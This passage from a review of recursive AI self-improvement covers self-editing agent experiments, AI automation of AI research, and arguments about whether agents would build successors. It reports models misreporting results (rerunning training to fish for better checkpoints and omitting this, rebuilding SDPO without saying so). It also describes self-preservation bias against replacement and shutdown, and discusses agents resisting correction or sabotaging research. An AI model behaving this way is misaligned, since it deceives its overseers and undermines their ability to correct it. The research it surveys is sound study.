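successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose one agent solves four of ten tasks and its descendants solve 50 of 90, while another solves six of ten and its descendants solve 30 of 90. The first clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, scores 54% and the second 36%, so the system is more likely to branch from the first agent even though it solved fewer tasks itself. Clade scores had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score on the two benchmarks. They have an advantage in predicting that score because they include descendants' results, although the researchers removed the results most closely tied to the one they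 were predicting.

The new system's practical benefit was mostly speed. Both systems started from an agent that solved 40% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench. The new system reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, but the new system used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it used 347 hours, compared with 2,385.

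A longer run on all 500 tasks in the benchmark raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The researchers then tested the resulting agent on a related benchmark, excluding every task it could have seen. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its original ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed harness, using the same model. The evolved harness was therefore about as good as the human-designed one, solving just one more task out of 207.

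Descendants' scores are still an imperfect measure of how good an agent is at improving agents. A child inherits its parent's code, so an agent with a well-organised harness may have successful descendants even if it is no better than others at making changes. Wang and colleagues show that task scores are a poor guide to which lineages will do well, but they do not show that agents in the successful lineages became better at making improvements. Testing that would require giving different agents the same agent to improve.

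### Hyperagents and the transfer test

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes from a team that includes researchers at Meta and two of the people behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. In that earlier system, people wrote the step that suggests what to change, and the agent couldn't alter it. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which makes the changes, in one program that the meta agent can edit. The meta agent makes up most of the improvement process, but in this experiment it couldn't control how new versions were scored or which versions were chosen as their parents. The first meta agent's instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

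On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one, with its score rising from 8.4% to 26.7%. It outperformed the old one on other kinds of task, including predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing a reward function, a scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. Over 100 rounds, its score rose from zero to 71% on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on reward design. With the original meta agent frozen, the final scores were zero and 0.213.

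The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on both new tasks because its suggestions were all about programming. After the researchers manually rewrote the step that produces those suggestions to suit the tasks, it reached 59% and 0.348, not significantly worse than the hyperagents. The hyperagents had in effect made this adjustment themselves.

For the transfer test, the researchers gave hyperagents from these runs an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and measured its improvement@50, the gain from the best of up to 50 new task agents it makes. They also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately to see which mattered. Each figure is the median of five runs.

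| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Original | From earlier runs | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| From earlier runs | Original | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a self-rewriting system has improved its own improver. The first and third rows start from the same task agent, so only the meta agent can explain the difference. The meta agent had also learned on unrelated tasks, so it can't have just memorised facts about mathematics grading. Agents from the hand-adjusted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same kind of test.

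The code shows some of what the meta agents had learned. One had written a program to record every version's scores and calculate whether they were rising. It also kept notes, and in one it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths. In a later note, it recorded that version 66 had started accepting 94% of papers, and set out a correction.

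The 62-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because much of it may have come from fixing the format of the answers. The starting task agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because the model couldn't grade mathematics. The original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 attempts. The test clearly separates a competent improver from a very poor one, but it provides much less evidence about whether a competent improver can turn itself into an excellent one.

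A longer experiment gives some reason for doubt. Hyperagents kept editing both halves of themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those with earlier experience improved faster at first, but they ended at 64% and those starting from scratch at 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Improving an agent that is already good is a harder test. A hyperagent with earlier experience worked on ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had designed, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Giving the original meta agent the same grader and the same number of rounds would show how much of that gain came from the hyperagent being better at improving agents.

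Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. In their paper on introspection, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's top level.

Another way to assess an improver is to look at all the versions it produces, since the best one may be partly the result of luck. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) does this for Hyperagents and for a variant that predicts the effect of each change before making it. In the median run of the ordinary system, new versions solved an average of 17% of ten preliminary programming tasks, and only 5% of versions qualified for the full evaluation. With predictions, the average was 29.5%, and 45% of versions qualified. A predictor that kept learning during the run also did better than a frozen one, which suggests that this part of the improver got better with experience.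 As with clades, though, the averages partly reflect the code that each version inherited.

### When the tests change too

In all these systems, people chose the tests and the agents couldn't change them. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators evolve as well. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

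An agent that grades its own work could learn to grade too generously, so the system limits when and how an evaluator can change. It divides the search into periods and uses one fixed evaluator in each. During each period, it also develops alternative evaluators and scores them against an external standard, such as human experts' grades for mathematical proofs. At the end of the period, an alternative replaces the current evaluator only if it does better by that standard. After a replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they aren't comparable with the new evaluator's scores.

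The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. The researchers kept the benchmark's own tests and added an evolving code reviewer as a second evaluator. For comparison, they ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with hyperagents and fixed evaluators. Both searches ran the programming agents at low reasoning effort. The table compares the best harness from each search with a minimal harness running the same model, on tasks used in neither search.

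| Reasoning effort | Minimal harness | Evolved with fixed evaluators | Evolved with an evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The new harness added 13.3 points at low effort but only 2.7 at high effort, where the harness from the comparison search did slightly worse than the minimal one. The model could also achieve most of the low-effort gain without the new harness, by thinking for longer.

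Iacob and colleagues directly measured the evaluators, which are part of the improver. Their evolved proof grader agreed with human graders more often than the best grader from the comparison search, and took a third of the computation to find. They don't make the same comparison for the agents that write the changes. The DeepSWE result also doesn't show how much improving the reviewer helped, since having any reviewer at all might have helped.

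Results are harder to interpret where the final judges are also AI systems. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved paper-writing agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator version. But one of the four reviewers came from the system itself, and the strictest accepted only 5%. No human reviewers read the papers. In proof writing, the evolved agent's average grade was 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed system, a difference well within the margin of error. The evolved agent produced fewer perfect proofs, 48.3% against 55.0%.

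Iacob and colleagues found a way to correct a reviewer's bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer from the comparison search accepted these papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The researchers collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, but was somewhat less accurate overall.

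### Were the successors more capable than the agents that made them?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's result on SWE-bench contradicts the plain version of the prior-capability argument. An agent that could solve 20% of the tasks began a series of rewrites that led to one that could solve 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did the tasks and wrote the changes. But OpenAI's o1 suggested what to change, and the researchers chose it because it reasoned better than the other models they could use. The benchmark's human-written tests also supplied outside information, so this was not the closed system that Mahoney had in mind.

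The Polyglot result is much weaker evidence against the argument, because the model that wrote the changes already scored higher than the agent it produced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes, and it scored 32.0% in the original harness. The finished agent, which used o3-mini to do the tasks, scored 30.7%.

Later experiments also used a stronger model or setting to write the changes than to do the tasks. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine's SWE-bench runs, GPT-5 wrote the changes and the smaller GPT-5 mini did the tasks. In the Red Queen experiment on DeepSWE, the meta agent ran at high effort and the programming agents at low effort. The new harness solved 82.1% of the tasks at low effort, but the same model in a minimal harness already solved 83.0% at high effort. So the successor mostly matched, with less thinking, what its maker could already do. At medium and high effort, the new harness solved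 85.7%, slightly more than the unmodified model could at any setting.

Better harnesses also bring out ability that a model already has. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model the Darwin Gödel Machine used and played no part in the search, scored 19.0% on SWE-bench in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one. Its predecessor had scored 20% in the original harness. The newer model was surely no worse at programming, so the original harness must have been limiting its score. On Polyglot, by contrast, the evolved harness added only about one point to the score of either Claude model, perhaps because it removed obstacles that only another model had faced.

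Some of the gain may also come from using more computation. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each task on one attempt. If it made three independent attempts and could always recognise a correct one, it would solve about 49% of tasks (1 − 0.8³) without becoming any better at programming. Real gains from repetition are smaller, because agents fail some tasks on every attempt and can't always tell which attempt is right. But the evolved agents did make repeated attempts, so a fair comparison would give the original agent the same amount of computation.

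The gains are still real, because a harness that gets more out of the same model and the same computation makes a more capable system. The ability was in the model all along only in the sense that some harness would have brought it out, which resembles the "eventual ability" reading of Yampolskiy's proof. A person or program still had to find that harness. These experiments can't show a model producing a better model. Switching to a newer model can also improve performance more than a long search does. With GPT-5 mini, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 53.2% of SWE-bench before making any changes, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best version had solved of its sample after two weeks.

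An agent also needs to be a good enough programmer that some of its changes work before it can begin improving itself, though it doesn't need its successor's abilities. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* reports that three open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken changes when used to run Hyperagents, which forced a switch to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) asked agents to build other agents for mathematics, science and programming tasks. The resulting agents rarely matched ones that people had designed, and the few that did came mostly from the strongest commercial models.

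## How far are AI systems now building their own successors?

Self-editing agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine leave their foundation models unchanged. Producing a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires choosing a direction, coming up with ideas, writing code, collecting data, running experiments, managing a long training run and deciding which results to believe. No AI system does all of this yet, but AI now does part of almost every step. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much of each step AI does than whether it builds its own successor.

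Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. It splits these into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. OpenAI has used the same scheme to sort its own agents' output, and *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that output grew in every category between January and August. Code was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs then grew noticeably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. However, the amount of text is a poor guide to importance, since a decision about what to train next can be one sentence long.

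### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Claude wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and it now writes more than 80%. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026, it asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its best model compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

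Faster coding speeds up a project only as far as the rest of the work allows, a principle known as Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/16, or about 56%, of its original time, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Anthropic has this problem already, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

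Choosing what to do next is harder to measure than writing code. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 proposed a step that beat the researcher's 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

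Those moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked ones where the researchers had made mistakes. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. On these figures, always following Claude would beat always following the researcher only if researchers made mistakes at more than about two-thirds of such moments.

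OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June, its agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

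EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main success rates from a follow-up report in November. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

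These rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI has found that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, so a rate that doubles while the work gets harder may understate how much the agents have improved. The agents still need help, however, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day, and quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

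### Can an agent find a new training method?

A company that measures its own agents on its own tasks can't easily show whether they would discover anything new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test that Epoch AI designed for this. In the test, an agent has to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and the agent had never seen it.

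Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the same task. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. Each model's score was its improvement over that method, as a share of SDPO's improvement.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar running times, this fell to 15%. Sol's method also seemed to be a copy of earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

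Both models nevertheless reported success, after repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. If chance typically moves a score by about one point in either direction, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its reruns entirely. This is a serious fault in a system meant to improve itself, because it would build useless changes into its successor and record them as progress.

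The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so for them the task was closer to implementing a known idea. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

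The test covers only one discovery and sets a high standard, because SDPO worked well enough to publish, while nobody sees the many human ideas that failed. Most researchers who had to invent a technique with the same computing budget and no internet would probably fall short of SDPO too. The high standard is less of an excuse for the misleading write-ups.

### Can an agent answer an open research question?

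The agents in Epoch AI's test knew which score to raise, but much research has no such score. Some developers have therefore submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an acceptance proves little, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

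Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two research teams with papers that nobody outside the teams had read, and gave each paper's main question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned personas and the other TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Having spent months on the same question, they could judge the work in detail.

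| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both reviews were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human teams. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped them. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction after that. They finished with hours left and more than half the money for the model unspent.

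The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments, so failing to recognise bad work was not their only problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

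Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, team members acknowledge that their known position in the debate about recursive self-improvement could have influenced their choices. They recruited colleagues who disagree with them and published the reviews so that others can check them. The team still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on their first conclusions.

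### Known tasks and new methods

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers who expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two years later, the evidence mostly supports this. Agents are very good at speeding up code that already works, but much worse at finding a new training method or answering an open question.

The prior-capability argument would imply the same difference. An agent that speeds up its successor's training code is applying skills it already has, but by that argument it has nothing to build a new training method from.

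But the argument explains the failures badly. Models that already knew about SDPO couldn't match it either, so a missing idea can't be the whole problem. And agents have sometimes found better methods than people. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem that bears directly on building successors. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong one scored 80 after training on correct answers, the strong model would score about 65 with the researchers' method and about 79 with the agents'.

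The agents designed all the experiments themselves. However, they worked for 800 hours in total, far more than the two researchers could have worked, and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The quality of the external check explains more of the pattern. When an agent rewrites training code, a timer shows within minutes whether the code is faster, and a 52-fold speedup can't be luck. The supervision problem also had a clear score. Epoch AI's test had a score, but chance affected it enough for the agents to fool themselves or their readers. The agents did worst in the shadow evaluations, which had no score. These are only a handful of experiments with different models and budgets, so the pattern may not last. It does suggest that the agents struggle with noisy or missing feedback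 rather than with novelty itself, which would also fit Claude's new proof about invariant subspaces.

How much this weakness matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that great new ideas, such as the Transformer network design behind current models, arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. AI as Normal Technology expects agents to bring quick gains in efficiency, which is easy to measure, but doubts that these gains will add up to broad self-improvement. Neither side has measured how much of recent progress came from each kind of work.

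Results from November 2026 don't settle the question, but they show that the newest models still fall short on open-ended work. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a test in which agents get 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine-learning problems and must develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

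Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, partly because tests run out of difficult tasks. METR, where they work, estimates how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR had too few longer tasks to give a more precise estimate than at least 16 hours.

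### Proposals to slow the process down

The companies that report these gains have also asked for ways to slow them. In June 2026, as Scientific American reported, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expects it would pause if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. If one company stopped alone, another would take the lead. Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

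In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but proposes a law requiring a company with a much stronger new model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training.

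Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would last half to three-quarters of a doubling period. The wait would give evaluators time to study a model before its work became part of its successor, after which a hidden fault would be harder to trace.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a waiting rule might slow overall progress less than it seems. In August 2026, it moved its Astra model into more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing used to train Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Under such a rule, a company could similarly keep using its chips and let its older models continue the research.

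David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Assessments and outside tests cost a large company a small part of its budget, but they could keep a smaller rival out of the market, and the firms that asked for the rules would probably help write them. The objection is stronger against the assessments and tests than against the wait, because only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait, and its rivals would have time to catch up.

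## Would an agent choose to create a more capable successor?

An agent that can build a more capable successor may still have a reason not to, because the successor might pursue different goals. Whether the agent would build one depends on its own goals and on how it compares possible futures.

### Why almost any goal favours improvement

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would try to improve itself, whatever its goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games would have a reason to improve its algorithm, because a better one would win it more games for as long as it runs.

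The robot has a similar reason to protect its goal. If a change to its code made it prefer checkers, it would win fewer games of chess. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also doubts that designers could stop them from improving themselves. A system that can't edit its own code could write a separate program to do the work, or run new code on top of the old.

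Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goal, so that editing the stored goal is the best way to achieve it. If its goal is very long, it might delete the parts it never expects to need. Or it might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter attacks.

### Which agents would protect their goals?

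In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it scores the future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

Suppose the agent expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it keeps its goal. If it changes its goal, it will win none, because it will no longer have any reason to try. The table shows how three kinds of agent would compare the two options.

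| Agent | How it scores the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 60 | 100 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will play as it does now | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, predicting how it will really play | 60 | 0 | Keeps it |

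After changing its goal, the hedonistic agent may care only about surviving and preventing anyone from changing the goal back. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it could drift into different goals or damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even if it can rewrite itself in any way at any time. It can still accept useful changes, such as code that runs faster.

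The proof assumes that the agent always makes the best choice and knows what each modification will do. The realistic agent protects bad goals as well as good ones, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in the original goal. It might also still tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened.

A realistic agent protects its goals, but not necessarily its abilities. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the simpleton gambit, a thought experiment to find out which agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than it could any other way, but only by making itself unable to choose further actions.

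An agent can have a good reason to create a *less* capable successor. Suppose a trading program expects to earn $1 million over its lifetime, and someone offers it $10 million to turn itself into a program that does nothing. If money is all it values, it should accept. But if the offer turns out to be false, the program has given up its future earnings and can do nothing to recover them.

### Salib's argument

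A realistic agent would reject a successor that it knew to have different goals, but it might not know what goals the successor would have. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems in this position would decline to build a successor. People worry that an AI more capable than themselves could have different goals and take the resources they need, and Salib argues that an AI has the same reason to worry about a more capable successor.

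An agent that copies its goal into a successor may still end up competing with it. Suppose an AI's training rewarded it for each paper clip it made. If it trains its successor with the same rule, the successor is rewarded only for the clips it makes itself, so the two compete for metal.

The AI could avoid this by using a rule that counts the clips made by both itself and its successor, but the successor might still learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training, instead of what the reward was for. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When researchers moved the AI to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all, although half were useless.

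In the same way, the first AI might have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor learns to value casting them in moulds. The first AI would consider every cast clip a waste of metal. It can't copy its own learned goal into the successor, because that goal is stored somewhere in billions of parameters it can't interpret.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can avoid it. Most people can follow the argument, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the intended goals. If AI systems gain these abilities in order of difficulty, there will be a period when they could build better successors but choose not to. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. This would give people time to solve alignment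 before AI advances further.

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Let V be how much the agent expects to achieve as it is, W how much a successor with the same goals would achieve, and p the probability that the successor has those goals. If a successor with other goals would achieve nothing the agent values, the agent should build one when

pW > V

If the successor would achieve three times as much as the agent, the agent has to be more than one-third confident that their goals match for building it to be worthwhile. If it would achieve a hundred times as much, the threshold falls to 1%. Salib's conclusion therefore holds only if the agent seriously doubts that the successor shares its goals or expects a fairly modest gain from building it.

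### Would the danger stop it?

Many improvements involve little risk to an agent's goals. An agent could move to faster chips, or find a method that gives the same answers in a tenth of the time. It could also rewrite only its harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Salib replies that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get much faster hardware, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities. Neither reply applies well to an ordinary software speedup.

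The AIs that people would most like to succeed may also be the ones the danger deters most. An AI that only wants paper clips might be able to confirm that its successor wants the same, while one with complicated humane values could not. This objection applies better to programs with a written utility function than to neural networks, in which nobody can reliably read or install even a simple goal.

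Even if nine AIs decline to build successors, a tenth that doesn't see the danger or doesn't care may build one and soon overtake the rest. Salib answers that there may be only a few such systems at first, and that they might cooperate better than people do by showing one another their code. But if their goals are hidden in uninterpretable parameters, seeing the code won't reveal whether another AI intends to keep its promise, so they will find it hard to trust one another for the same reason they are wary of successors.

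An agent that doesn't build a successor may not survive anyway. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says companies can be expected to switch off or retrain misaligned AIs, which gives those AIs a reason to resist or escape. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its owners will soon replace it with something that doesn't share its goals. V then falls to a tenth of its former value. If the successor could avoid being replaced in this way, the agent in the earlier example would need only about 3% confidence in the successor's goals, instead of 33%.

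A laboratory model's developers decide whether to build its successor, and if the model refused to help, they could retrain it or use another. A reluctant model could affect the outcome mainly by hiding its reluctance, for example by adding subtle errors to the training code or trying to pass its own goals to the successor. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research in this way. The lack of any plateau by late 2026 is weak evidence against his prediction, because the models had little influence over whether their successors were built.

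### How language models treat their replacements

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give fair advice about their own replacement. It used 1,000 scenarios in which a new model scored up to five percentage points higher on average than the one in use. Each of 23 models considered every scenario twice, once as the model in use and once as the proposed replacement.

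A consistent adviser would give the same recommendation in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model said the upgrade wasn't worth making when it was the one in use, but recommended the same upgrade when it was the replacement. The rate was over 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before it answers. It was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for its successor, GPT-5.2.

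The models were most biased when the upgrade was small. When playing the model in use, they often mentioned switching costs that the scenario didn't include, then dismissed the same costs when playing the successor. More reasoning reduced the bias. For one small OpenAI model, the rate fell from 70% at low reasoning effort to 55% at medium and 38% at high. The bias also fell when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model, and rose when it described the successor as a competitor.

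These results don't show that the models want to survive. The models only gave advice about imaginary upgrades, and a model that is given a role may argue for it as a lawyer argues for a client. But a company that asks a model whether to replace that model would get biased advice whether or not the model wants to survive.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, changed what models regard as themselves. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers to what "I" refers to: the model's parameters, the running process, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues stated an identity without expressing wishes or value judgments. The researchers then asked the models to approve or reject changes to themselves.

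| What the model learned to identify with | Proposed change | Increase in rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its parameters | Delete every copy of them | 45 points |
| The running process | End it and start another | 52 points |
| Its model family | Delete the other versions and develop no more | 27 points |
| Its preferences | Replace them | 24 points |
| Its goal | Replace it | 8 points |

In 14 of the 20 other combinations, the models rejected changes less often than before training, so they hadn't become more resistant to change in general. Models that identified with their parameters approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18% of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model. Before training, the figures were 47% and 58%.

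The trained models tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when Hao and Ho gave them control over it. The models only chose among written options, so this isn't evidence that they would act the same way in a real training run. The result does show that a model's attitude to its successor can change a great deal without any training about successors. Salib's AIs, which see a more capable successor as a rival, are therefore only one possibility. A model that sees the successor as itself may be happy to build it, whether or not its developers want it to.

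### Errors that build up over generations

An agent that tries to preserve its goals can still lose them through small mistakes. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study a slightly imperfect version of Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

Suppose an agent can earn up to one point at each step and values each step 1% less than the one before, so the whole future is worth at most 100 points. Suppose also that its choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.01 points. A modification that ruined everything from step 918 onwards would cost less than 0.01 points by the agent's present reckoning, so the agent might accept it. When step 918 arrives, it has lost everything. In general, the worst possible loss after t steps is

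min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

where ε is the size of the error and γ, here 0.99, is how much the agent values each step relative to the one before. The loss grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. It grows faster in agents that care less about the future. If the agent values each step 10% less than the last, it could lose everything by step 67.

Other imperfections don't get worse with time. An agent that always makes the best choice by its own standards never accepts a change that looks worse to it. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 points per step, it loses at most 2 of the 100 points. But if its beliefs about its environment are wrong by 0.01, it can lose up to 99.5 points, even though this loss doesn't grow with time either.

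These are worst-case figures for an agent that can change itself in any way and has nobody to correct it. They show that a goal-preserving agent offers no guarantee once its choices are even slightly imperfect, as any real agent's will be.

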